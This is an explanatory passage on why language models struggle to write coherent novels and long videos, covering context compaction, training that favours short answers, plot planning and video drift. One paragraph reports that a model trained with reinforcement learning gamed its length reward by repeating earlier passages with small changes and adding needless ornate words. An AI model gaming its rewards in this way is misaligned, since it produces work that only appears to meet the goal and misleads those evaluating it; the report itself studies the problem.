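Keeping the old text in the window is fairly cheap, at least for a single book. If a program writes a 100,000-word novel in 40 equal chapters and resends all the earlier ones each time, it sends about 2.6 million tokens in all. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so resending the chapters would cost about $21 and writing them about $5. Replacing the earlier chapters with a 2,000-token summary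 in each request would cut the $21 to 64 cents. With twice as many chapters of the same length, resending them would cost about four times as much, because each new chapter adds to every later request.

Agents cost much more to run. An agent that takes 1,000 steps with half a million tokens in its window at each step sends 500 million tokens, which costs $4,000 at the same price. Discounts for repeated text reduce all these costs, but long-running agents eventually outgrow any window, so developers have them summarise old context and continue from the summary, a process usually called compaction.

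### What a summary loses

*KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, contains a short argument for why compaction can't be safe in general. Call the history *H* and its summary *C*(*H*). A summary is shorter than the history, so two different histories can have the same summary:

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂

Suppose Dr Vale is born in 1961 in one version of a novel and in 1963 in another, but is described in both summaries as "a psychiatrist in late middle age". A model that sees only the summary can't tell which version it is writing, so if it needs the date in chapter 38, it can only guess. A longer summary makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

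*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a comparison of compaction methods for coding agents, describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later. This prediction is unusually hard in fiction. Mystery writers deliberately make a clue look unimportant when it first appears, so a summary that keeps whatever seems important will tend to drop it. *Narrative World Model* (2026), which proposes a memory system for fiction, criticizes rolling summaries for losing details that later matter to the plot.

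Summarising a long text is itself a long-context task. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model compressing 96,000 tokens, less than one novel, attends poorly to the whole input and produces short, inconsistent summaries.

Exact details seem to suffer most. In Wan and Chen's stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, contradictions about characters' appearance rose from 1.08 per 10,000 words at 20,000 words to 1.32 at 100,000 when the model worked from a rolling summary. When it worked from a structured record of the story, the rate fell from 0.72 to 0.65. At 100,000 words, the rolling summary also produced about four times as many confused names as the record. With either method, characters knew things they couldn't have known less than 0.1 times per 10,000 words.

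Developers have begun to let models go back to the original text. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. Its coding tool Codex now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared ways of compacting context on long agent tasks and found that none consistently beat a plain summary written by the model itself. Even saving the full earlier context to a file that the agent could consult made no consistent difference. One likely reason is that a coding agent can usually recover a lost detail by reopening the program it is working on or rerunning the tests. But a novelist can find a character's date of birth only in the earlier chapters.

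## How does training favour short outputs?

A model may also neglect chapter 2 because its training did little to reward using it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and a fact from far back in the text has little effect on its score. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to answer requests by imitating example answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards answers that score well. Both of these later stages rely on answers that are mostly short.

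### What the average loss rewards

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and its loss on that token is −log *p*. The loss is 0 for a certain and correct prediction, 1 when *p* is 37 per cent, and 4 when *p* is 1.8 per cent. Training lowers the average loss over all *n* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, exp(*L*).

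Suppose 1,000 tokens of a novel have an average loss of 2.0, and 5 of them depend on a fact from a distant chapter, such as who has Anna's ring. If the model learns to use that fact, its loss on those five tokens might fall from 4 to 1. The average loss then falls from 2.0 to 1.985, or by less than 1 per cent. The model could gain just as much by making each of the other 995 tokens slightly more likely, for example by raising a probability from 13.5 to 13.7 per cent. Many such gains come from grammar and common phrases, which the model can learn from nearby words.

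Real books give results similar to those for this invented passage. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, gave three models between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens of context and measured how well they predicted six old books. The average loss of one model, Yi-6B-200K, fell by about 4 per cent, from 2.105 with 2,000 tokens to 2.015 with 64,000. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced it by less than half a per cent.

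Distant text helps so little partly because of how language is structured. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured the mutual information between two characters in a text, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In English and French it fell roughly as a power of the distance. In a Markov model, which predicts each symbol from its current state alone, it falls exponentially. At a distance of 100 characters, a power law with an exponent of −1/2 leaves a tenth of the original dependence, whereas the Markov model they plotted leaves less than a ten-millionth. Each distant character therefore carries some information, but very little. The study measured characters, not facts, and much of the long-range dependence in its Wikipedia sample came from formatting code.

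Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can use a long text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that LLaMA2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, had perplexity comparable to that of models with far longer windows. In *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared nine models' perplexity with their scores on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks. They found a correlation of −0.18, where −1 would mean that lower perplexity always went with better scores.

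Fang and colleagues looked for the tokens that depend on distant text. For each token, they compared the probability that a strong model gave it with the full context and with only a short stretch before it, such as 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens became at least seven times as likely with the full context. A token can pass this test by depending on something a few paragraphs back, so tokens that depend on an earlier chapter must be rarer still. When they calculated perplexity only on the tokens identified as depending on distant text, its correlation with models' LongBench scores was −0.96.

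### Does the averaging matter?

Averaging the loss equally over all tokens may do little harm, since it doesn't penalise coherence. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) points out that equal weights are the right choice with unlimited data, because the model with the lowest average loss then matches real text exactly, including links between distant passages. But coherence lowers the average loss only slightly and late in training, and real training stops before the model has made every small gain.

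The other reason is that distant text may make more than a few tokens easier to predict. When Hu and colleagues doubled the context, 40 to 55 per cent of tokens became easier to predict. But 35 to 46 per cent became harder, so many of these changes may be noise. The models also became more confident with longer contexts, whether or not they were right.

A more direct test is to change how much each token counts in training. Helm and colleagues give extra weight to tokens on which a model with a shorter context and one with a longer context have different losses. In their example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the name Melquíades reappears after an absence of about 10,000 tokens. A model with a window of 8,000 tokens had a loss of 4.84 on the first token of the name, compared with 3.76 for a model that could see the earlier mentions.

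Researchers tested different weightings while extending the context window of Llama-3 8B from 8,192 tokens to 32,768. On the RULER tests at full length, the model scored 88.8 with the best weighting and 87.4 with equal weights. Another weighting raised its LongBench score from 44.4 to 46.5 but lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 63.4 to 60.2. Fang and colleagues tried a similar method and report gains of up to 22 per cent on a retrieval test.

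These gains suggest that averaging does modest harm. They come from reading tests, and neither study measured whether the retrained models wrote more consistent stories.

The length of the training texts may matter more than the weights. Llama-3 8B was originally trained on windows of 8,192 tokens, about 6,000 words, so chapter 2 and chapter 30 of a novel never appeared together in one window. According to Fang and colleagues, developers at the time pretrained on short contexts because of the cost, then fine-tuned on longer ones. Long examples are also scarce for video models, because much of their training data consists of short clips.

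### Example answers and the 2,000-word ceiling

A model ends its answer by generating a special end token, just as it generates any other token. If every example answer in fine-tuning ends within a few hundred words, the model learns to give the end token a high probability around that length.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words and found that none wrote much more than 2,000. To find the cause, they fine-tuned one model, GLM-4-9B, on about 180,000 example answers, removing all those above a certain length:

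| Longest example answer kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The second and third training sets differ by only about 3,400 examples, yet the longest output doubled. Only about 180 examples in the original collection were longer than 2,000 words, which fits the limit on output length that Bai and colleagues found in other models.

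Bai and colleagues built 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words by having GPT-4o plan each text and write it one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs in its context. Models trained on these examples could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in one response. The researchers attribute the remaining limit to a lack of longer examples, since fewer than 100 exceeded 20,000 words.

Long examples alone weren't enough, however. Bai and colleagues also tried 6,000 existing texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, for which a model wrote matching instructions. A model trained on these did no better at length than one trained on ordinary examples, and scored zero for length on requests of 4,000 words or more. They suspect that the texts were messy web pages and that the instructions didn't resemble real requests. So the examples have to show a model answering the kind of request that users make, and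 almost no such answers exist at novel length.

The way developers average the loss in fine-tuning can also favour short answers. If they average it within each answer and then across answers, each token of a 200-token answer counts 50 times as much as each token of a 10,000-token answer. Bai and colleagues found that this method worked poorly for long outputs, so they averaged the loss over all tokens instead.

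### Ratings and rewards for long works

Developers also train models on preferences. A person or a judge model compares two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred one more likely. A rater who compares two 300-word answers can't reward a model for remembering something from 28 chapters earlier. Gurung and Lapata (2025) note in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* that the little reinforcement learning research involving creative writing typically used short pieces. Even for *LongWriter*, which was designed to produce long texts, the preference data consisted of about 50,000 pairs of ordinary chat answers and 4,000 pairs of long ones.

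Having people rate whole novels would be extremely expensive. At 250 words a minute, a reader needs more than 13 hours to compare two 100,000-word novels, so 50,000 comparisons would take more than 600,000 hours. Judge models are much cheaper, but they miss contradictions and often disagree with experts about long texts.

A score for a whole book is also a weak signal, because it doesn't show which words earned it. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer *i* gets an advantage

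*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the scores)/(standard deviation of the scores)

where *r*ᵢ is its score. Training then makes every token of an answer more likely if *A*ᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four novels score 6, 7, 7 and 8. The best has an advantage of 1.4, which applies equally to all of its roughly 133,000 tokens. If Anna wears the missing ring in that novel, training makes the mistake more likely too. Over a great many novels, those with fewer contradictions should score higher and the effect should come through, but each novel provides only one number to learn from. Mathematics and programming have an advantage here, because a checker can score long pieces of work cheaply and exactly.

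### Attempts to train for length

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write at length without any example answers. The reward had three equal parts:

- The length score was highest when the text fell within a target range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay.
- The writing score came from a model trained on human preferences, which was meant to capture fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
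- The format score checked that the model wrote a plan before its answer, and penalised repetition.

Before this, Wu and colleagues continued the model's pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from novels and other books. They cut these texts into sequences of at most 32,768 tokens, too short to hold a complete novel of ordinary length. The model's outputs were limited to 14,000 tokens, about 10,500 words.

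Reinforcement learning worked better than training on example answers. On 100 writing requests, where a judge model chose between pairs of answers, the version trained on examples had an Elo rating of 964, and the version trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point had 1221. After the extra pretraining on books, the ratings were 971 and 1447. But only 40 per cent of the requests called for more than 2,000 words, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well the models would write novels.

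The model also learned to exploit the rewards. It sometimes reached the target length by repeating earlier passages with small changes, which the repetition penalty didn't detect. It also favoured stock openings such as "Early morning" and added sophisticated words that the text didn't need. None of the three scores measured contradictions. Li and colleagues counted them and found about the same density in the finished model's stories as in Grok 4's, although the finished model's were nearly five times as long. Training for length evidently didn't make the model unusually inconsistent.

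Gurung and Lapata avoided scoring a whole book by training a small model to plan one chapter at a time. They used 30 books published in 2024 or later, averaging 139,000 tokens each. For each chapter, the model received a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter in full and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasoned about this material and wrote a more detailed plan.

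The reward depended on the chapter that the human author had written. A frozen copy of the model calculated the perplexity of the real chapter with the plan and without it, and the improvement was

*I* = (1 − perplexity with plan/perplexity without plan) × 100

A plan that lowered the perplexity from 10 to 9.85, a 1.5 per cent improvement, would earn a reward of 0.9 out of 1. Any improvement above 2 per cent earned the full reward, which shows how small the gains were.

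People who worked in creative writing then compared chapters written by the 7-billion-parameter model. They had an estimated 76.5 per cent chance of preferring a chapter written from a trained plan to one written without a plan. The figure was 81.2 per cent for creativity and 80.0 for language, but only 52.9 for plot and 46.7 for characters, the two questions closest to coherence. Each figure rests on about 20 comparisons, so the differences could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect from a reward that averages over every token of the chapter. A plan can score well by making the wording more predictable, even if the chapter gets a distant fact wrong.

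### Missing the requested length

Models have trouble reaching a requested length even on repeated attempts. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 the same instruction five times each. When asked for a 20,000-word story in 100 sections, GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1,854. LongWriter-8B, one of the models trained on Bai and colleagues' long examples, averaged 6,320 words, with a standard deviation of 2,866. Some models stopped early with a phrase such as "I hope these sections are helpful", and others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last.

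He and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention to the instructions. In two small Qwen models, this attention spiked at the start of each new section. One model's attention fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens, and its text began to repeat. The other had an abnormally large spike at about token 750, just before it skipped to the final section. These patterns are correlations from a few runs, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards short texts in the training data may also contribute.

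One remedy involved no training. A program blocked the end marker until the last section, blocked stock closing phrases, and made the next section's title much more likely once the current section was long enough. With this help, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 15,651 words, compared with 445 on its own, and a judge model gave the long stories the same quality score as the short ones. The model could therefore already write at length, and its training had mainly taught it to stop early. The judge's score doesn't show whether the 100 sections were consistent with one another.

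Newer models come much closer to the requested length, though not reliably. When Wan and Chen asked for a 10,000-word story in a single call, 74 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna's first attempts were within 20 per cent of the target, but only 21 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were. An accepted story took on average 1.3 calls to GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.9 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which suggests a retry usually worked.

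### How much does training explain?

Training on short answers convincingly explains the 2,000-word limit on outputs in 2024. Wan and Chen note that outputs have since grown from a few thousand words to tens of thousands. If short examples were also the main cause of contradictions, this growth should have made long outputs more consistent. GPT-5.6 Luna can usually write a 10,000-word story in one or two attempts, but Wan and Chen's judge still found about eight contradictions in each.

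A model can sometimes write well at length without training on long examples. Rajendhran and colleagues' small model largely kept its quality scores on stories up to three times as long as any it had trained on, though that result may not extend to consistency in a novel.

GPT-5 has a much lower contradiction density than GPT-4o. Better training may well have contributed to this, but so may private reasoning and general improvements in the model. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on short stories and one on long stories of equal quality, and count the contradictions in what each wrote at 10,000 and 100,000 words. *LongWriter* comes closest to this design, but it measured length and a judge's view of quality, not contradictions.

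Such an experiment would be hard to run at novel length. Wan and Chen say that high-quality writing at these lengths is extremely scarce and that the computation needed for training rises with the square of the length. On that estimate, a 100,000-word training example takes 100 times as much computation as a 10,000-word one.

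## Do models plan a story as a whole?

The last of the four proposed causes is that a model has no plan for the whole work. Early story programs, by contrast, kept track of causes and goals from beginning to end, but their prose was wooden. Their history helps explain what a story plan consists of and why nobody managed to extend one to the length of a novel.

### Programs with sound plots and poor prose

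James Meehan wrote the story generator TALE-SPIN at Yale in the 1970s. According to the survey *Story Generator Algorithms*, it made up stories about simple woodland creatures, starting by giving a character a goal. In *EP 5.2*, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) describes a story about a hungry bear named Arthur. The reader picked a bear and a bird, and the program created a basic set of facts for each.

Rules then determined what could happen, and Dehn (1981) gives examples in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN*. A bear who thought a bird was his friend could ask for a favour outright, but if they were less friendly he had to offer something in return, such as a worm. If the bird ate the worm, the worm no longer existed, so nobody could offer it again. A separate program, Mumble, produced the English. The Electronic Literature Organization, which hosts a later version of TALE-SPIN, describes Mumble as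 bare-bones and says its main design goal was to fit into the little memory left on the laboratory's computer.

Other programs gave the author goals too. Michael Lebowitz's UNIVERSE (1985) planned soap-opera plots around aims such as keeping two lovers apart, and Scott Turner's MINSTREL (1993) built tales of King Arthur's knights around a theme.

In *Narrative Planning* (2010), Mark Riedl and Michael Young combined the two approaches in a planner called IPOCL. A writer specifies how the story starts and ends, and the program finds actions that lead from one to the other. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it happens, and effects, which are true afterwards. For example, suppose the story starts with Anna at home and her ring in her brother's desk in Toronto, and must end with Anna having the ring.

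| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's grandmother dies | Her grandmother is alive | Anna wants the ring back |
| Anna flies to Toronto | Anna is at home | Anna is in Toronto |
| Anna takes the ring from the desk | Anna and the ring are in Toronto | Anna has the ring |

The program works backwards from the ending. Taking the ring would produce that ending, but Anna has to be in Toronto first, so the program adds the flight. It records each dependency as a causal link, such as the one from the flight to the theft, and prevents other events from breaking it. If the author also wants the brother to move to Vancouver and take the ring with him, that move has to come after the theft.

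An ordinary planner would stop there. The story contains no contradiction, but Anna crosses an ocean to rob her brother for no reason. IPOCL also requires a character's actions to serve that character's goals, and an earlier event to give rise to each goal, so it adds the grandmother's death. The death is an accident, so no character needs a reason to cause it. In Riedl and Young's audience test, people understood the characters' intentions better in IPOCL's plots than in plots from ordinary planners.

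These systems didn't scale because people had to write down everything that could happen in the story's world. *Story Generator Algorithms* describes a murder-story program whose stories differed only in who killed whom, how and why, and who found out. The only motives were greed, anger, jealousy and fear. Searching through possible plots was another obstacle. With 50 possible actions at each point, there are about 10³⁴ sequences of 20 actions. A planner can rule out most of them, but a novel has far more than 20 events.

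In *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013), Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues tried to remove the manual work. They collected simple stories about a situation, such as a bank robbery, from many people online, and their program inferred which events come before others and which rule each other out. The stories it produced were about as good as simple ones written by untrained people. But a novel includes many situations, most of them less predictable than a bank robbery.

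### What a plot needs beyond consistency

The theorist Tzvetan Todorov described a narrative as the passage from one state of affairs to another. On that view, a chapter in which nobody's situation changes doesn't advance the plot, however consistent it is. A plot also needs turning points, where events force the characters to change course, and each change in their situation has to cause the next.

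The philosopher Noël Carroll argued that a story has closure, or feels finished, when it has answered the most pressing questions it raised for readers. For example, readers may wonder whether Anna will forgive her brother. A writer who raises such a question early therefore has to answer it later.

If a ring seems important in chapter 2 and never returns, the story has broken a promise to the reader without contradicting itself. Ahuja and colleagues' logical definition of a plot hole wouldn't cover this, and a record of the world state wouldn't reveal it either, because the ring's owner hasn't changed. An author has to keep a separate list of what the story has set up but not yet resolved.

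### Turning points and familiar plots

In 2024, Tian and colleagues compared the overall arcs, turning points and emotional course of plots written by language models and by humans. According to a survey by Ma and colleagues, the models' plots were less diverse and weak on major setbacks and climaxes. The comparison used plot summaries, including Wikipedia's summaries of films, and the models are now old.

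*How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of action in prose. The study had four models continue the first sentences of old novels and stories for four chapters, then sorted every sentence by how it presented the setting. The human authors mostly showed characters moving through places and using objects, while the models favoured mood and sensation. In the first 15 sentences of the English stories, about 47 per cent of GPT-4.1's sentences presented the setting through mood and sensation, compared with 19 per cent of the human authors' sentences. The models kept this preference throughout their stories. The English originals date from 1800 to 1920, so part of the difference may be due to a change in literary fashion.

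Models also tend to choose the same events. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that. The policeman told the man to take the second street on the left in 50 continuations and the second on the right in 18. Sixteen continuations mentioned a bakery.

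To measure this, the team cut a story off after each segment *j* and had a model write many new continuations from that point. For each later segment *i* of the original, they counted the share of continuations, *p*ᵢⱼ, that contained a similar event. The segment's uniqueness score is

*SG*ᵢ = −(Σⱼ *λ*ʲ log *p*ᵢⱼ)/(Σⱼ *λ*ʲ)

where *λ* is less than 1, so that repeats count for more when the model had seen less of the story. An event that recurs in half the continuations contributes 0.69, and one that recurs in 1 per cent contributes 4.6. On 100 stories, events in the models' own stories recurred often, even between GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, while events from the human stories rarely did.

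The sameness has persisted in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) took 44 prompts from an amateur writing forum, with human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models answer the same prompts. Each comparison used one story as a reference and determined which of two others had the more similar plot. When the reference was a human story, another human story was closer than a model's only 30.8 per cent of the time. When the reference was a model's story, another story by that model was closer, usually in 80 to 90 per cent of cases.

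The automatic comparisons matched human annotators' judgments 82 per cent of the time. D K and Hatzel also showed models all the earlier stories and told them to write something as different as possible, which helped only a little.

Models that produce similar plots may still plan them, just as a writer who always uses the same plot may know the ending from the first line. But the similarity does suggest that models seldom make the choices that distinguish a plot, such as the policeman's refusal, unless prompted.

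### Keeping commitments

Interactive fiction tests planning more directly, because a player keeps interfering with the plot. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan et al., 2026) turns 100 film synopses into games in which one model narrates and another plays a character. Each game has three kinds of commitments: conditions that must stay true, events that must happen in a certain order, and goals the story must reach. After every turn, a third model checks the narrator's text against these commitments and a ledger of facts. The game ends when a conflict is confirmed, when the story has met all its goals, or after 100 turns.

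With a player who tried to derail the story, GPT-5.2 was the most durable narrator, but only 42 per cent of its games were still free of conflicts after 20 turns. Some of the results were:

| Narrator | Average turns | Share of plot covered | Commitments satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 13.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 5.2% |

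GPT-5.2 lasted twice as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 but covered less of the plot. At their average paces, GPT-5.2 would have covered about 30 per cent of the film in 100 turns, while DeepSeek-V3.2 would have reached the end. A narrator can apparently avoid contradictions by letting little happen, so a story with a good consistency score may barely advance its plot.

GPT-4o-mini's games lasted twice as long with a cooperative player, and 19 of 100 reached the turn limit instead of 3, but none of them met all the story's goals. A memory system cut the share of games with broken commitments from 26 to 4 per cent, but the share in which the narrator ignored the player's actions rose from 13 to 38 per cent.

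The low figures for commitments partly reflect the rules, since a game that ends after three turns can't reach a goal in the third act. Newer models would probably last longer. The cooperative games are more telling, because a narrator that lasts 100 turns with a willing player and still doesn't finish the story has trouble steering it toward an ending.

### Learning the rhythm of a story

Suspense has to rise and fall, and a model that makes every passage exciting leaves no room for a climax. Li, Kapadia and colleagues tried to teach models this rhythm in a November 2026 study, *Steering Readerly Dynamics*. They had a model score each segment of human stories and stand-up routines from 0 to 100 for suspense or humour, then trained a small model on these scores to predict how suspenseful or funny the next segment should be. A larger model, such as GPT-5.5, wrote six versions of that segment,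 and the system kept the one closest to the prediction.

Without this guidance, the larger model tended to put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas comedians alternate between setups and punchlines. With the guidance, the scores were 12 to 35 per cent closer to the human originals' scores, and the stories stayed largely coherent. Fine-tuning the writing model directly on human stories sometimes matched the rhythm as well, but reduced coherence by up to 30 per cent.

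These gains probably overstate what a reader would notice, because the same model scored the segments during writing and in the final test. Li, Kapadia and colleagues checked its scores against ten people and found that differences of less than 10 points meant little. The system also plans only one segment ahead. Still, the result suggests that models can learn at least part of good pacing from examples.

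### Threads left hanging

Dropped plot threads should be the clearest sign that a long story lacks a plan, and they appear to become much more common as stories get longer. In the stories that Wan and Chen's agent wrote with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they rose from 5.1 per cent of reported errors at 10,000 words to 11.8 per cent at 100,000. The rise was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Part of this rise comes from dividing a whole story's dropped threads by the length of its ending alone. Undoing that division gives about 0.4 dropped threads per short story and 0.9 per novel on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 1.1 and 1.8 on GPT-5.6 Luna. The novels were ten times as long as the short stories but had about twice as many dropped threads. Per 10,000 words of the whole story, the rate fell by about three quarters on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and four fifths on GPT-5.6 Luna.

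The results look worse in the agent's own notes, where it lists the story's open promises, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question, and removes each one when a chapter fulfils it. About one item was still open at the end of a 10,000-word story. With both models, about nine were still open at the end of a 100,000-word novel. Some of these may be questions the story deliberately leaves open, or fulfilled promises that the model didn't remove from the list. But the judge may also have missed threads that disappeared 60,000 words earlier, so the true number of broken promises in a novel is probably between one and nine.

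### Planning inside the model

A language model produces one token at a time, but it may plan further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets, tracking features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. After a first line ending in "grab it", the feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is good evidence of planning because suppressing the feature changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

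Models can contain some information about a whole answer before they start writing it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Zhichen Dong and colleagues trained probes on models' internal numbers at the end of the prompt. The probes could predict features of the answer such as its length and which character the model would choose for a story. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to guide its writing.

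A line of verse is about ten tokens long and a novel is about 133,000, so neither experiment shows that a model has planned an ending when it starts chapter 1. If each chapter comes from a separate call, the model also loses any ending it has planned but not written down, unless it can reconstruct that ending from the text it receives.

Models can write a plan, as they did in Wan and Chen's experiments, and outlines are now a standard method for long fiction. But the plot depends on whether the planned turns are good, and a model that tends to use familiar events in its prose may well use them in its outlines too.

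### Does a novel need an author's intent?

Some critics think the problem is more fundamental than a lack of planning. *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by an engineering student in China, argues that a novel depends on intent, a continuing sense of what each passage is for. A writer hides one fact and reveals another because of the effect this will have hundreds of pages later. Without that intent, the student writes, a machine's long novel becomes "an indefinitely extended middle".

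The essay also argues that a good novel takes a stand on which behaviour deserves reward or forgiveness, and that training on human preferences discourages this because a firm stand alienates some raters. Larger models wouldn't remove this pressure, which comes from the training objective. Finally, the essay attributes most of the models' weaknesses to a lack of lived experience. Novelists select from what they have seen and suffered, whereas a model learns from the books they wrote.

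Expert ratings offer some support for this. Ma and colleagues' survey describes a 2024 contest in which literary experts rated GPT-4's stories below a professional novelist's on every quality, and the researchers concluded that models lacked the intentionality of top novelists. But GPT-4 is several generations old. The student acknowledges relying largely on personal reading and calls the link between preference training and bland themes speculative.

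Wan and Chen treat length as an engineering problem. They keep the model fixed, build a system around it, and measure whether the stories get worse as they get longer. With their agent on GPT-5.6 Luna, the average writing-quality score was 9.26 out of 10 at 10,000 words and 9.24 at 100,000, and the contradiction density rose only from 6.8 to 7.2. On this view, a system can write a novel mostly by keeping an accurate list of its characters, events and promises.

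The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what models do unaided. The essay concedes that explicit planning and stored notes can compensate for some weaknesses, and Wan and Chen's agent does better than a rolling summary largely because it has such notes. The main disagreement is over which weaknesses remain once a model has notes. Quality scores that stay level are weak evidence on this point, because they come from a judge model, and judge models often disagree with experts about long texts. Ma, Yan and colleagues, who also work on consistency, call it "necessary but not sufficient", since a story without contradictions can still be flat and predictable.

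The strongest evidence against the essay's claim about training is the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which fine-tuning on one author's works won over expert readers. Blandness therefore seems to come at least partly from how developers train general assistants, and further training can remove it. The excerpts were short, though, and their firm point of view may have come from the author.

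The argument from lived experience is harder to test, because readers see only the text. Writers also don't need to have an intent before the first page. Many novelists start without knowing the ending, find out what the book is about as they write, and then revise the early chapters to fit. A model with the right tools could do the same, but Wan and Chen's agent rarely does. It keeps its outline fixed, and its tool for changing earlier chapters is only for errors of fact and continuity, so it can't go back and add a clue that sets up a new ending.

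## Why do generated videos lose track of people, places and plot?

A novel can mention the colour of a character's coat once and not return to it for ten chapters, but a video model has to draw the coat again in every frame that shows it. At 16 frames a second, a usual rate for research models, that means 960 frames for each minute the coat is on screen. Long videos therefore fail in ways that long stories don't, because the picture degrades and the coat can change colour without any one frame looking wrong. Long videos also fail much as stories do, when a character returns with a different face or an event has no effect on the next scene.

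### From a short clip to a long video

The models that researchers build on typically produce clips of 5 to 10 seconds, according to *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of a clip's length, so a one-minute clip needs 144 times as many as a five-second one. Training also needs far more memory than generation does, and long continuous footage is scarce.

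Researchers get longer videos by generating them in chunks. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Forcing*, describe how LongLive, a system with 1.3 billion parameters, does this:

1. The model generates a first chunk from noise and the text prompt.
2. It stores the chunk's keys and values, the numbers that attention will look up later.
3. To make each new chunk, it attends to the stored numbers for the first chunk and the two most recent ones, as well as to the chunk in progress.
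4. It stores the new chunk and discards the older of the two recent ones.

The model stores only the first chunk of video and the last two. Because the store never grows, the video can continue indefinitely without each new chunk needing more memory or compute, but the model keeps nothing from the chunks in between.

### Decay of the picture and loss of memory

Chang and colleagues distinguish two failures, error accumulation and forgetting. Error accumulation damages the picture by making colours too strong, shifting the exposure and sharpening edges unnaturally. They found such flaws within 30 seconds in a video from Kling, a commercial model made by the Chinese company Kuaishou. Forgetting changes the content. In their example, a girl has her back to the camera at the end of one clip, and a model that sees only those last frames has to invent her face for the next one. Researchers use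 "drift" for either failure, which makes their papers hard to compare.

Error accumulation and forgetting are not always easy to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues mention a red jacket that slowly turns orange. This is error accumulation, because the model still has the previous frames but copies them slightly wrong each time. If the jacket's owner left the room for a minute and came back in a different jacket, the cause would be forgetting.

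*TriTD* (2026), a paper on real-time video generation, derives an upper limit on the total error under simplified assumptions. Each chunk adds some error of its own, and a number *L* measures how strongly errors in the stored history carry over to the next chunk. In a video of *C* chunks, an error that enters at chunk *c* counts towards the total with the weight

*w*ₖ = (1 − *L*ᴷ)/(1 − *L*), where *K* = *C* − *c* + 1

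An error in the last chunk has a weight of 1. The weight of an error in the first chunk depends heavily on whether *L* is below or above 1:

| Carry-over *L* | Weight of a first-chunk error, 12 chunks | Weight of a first-chunk error, 120 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 21.4 | more than 900,000 |

If a model generates video in five-second chunks, a one-minute video takes 12 chunks and a ten-minute video takes 120. Errors in one chunk carry over into the next, multiplied by some factor. If that factor is below 1, early errors fade and the total error grows in proportion to the video's length, as contradictions in long stories roughly do. If it is above 1, errors grow with each chunk until the video becomes incoherent.

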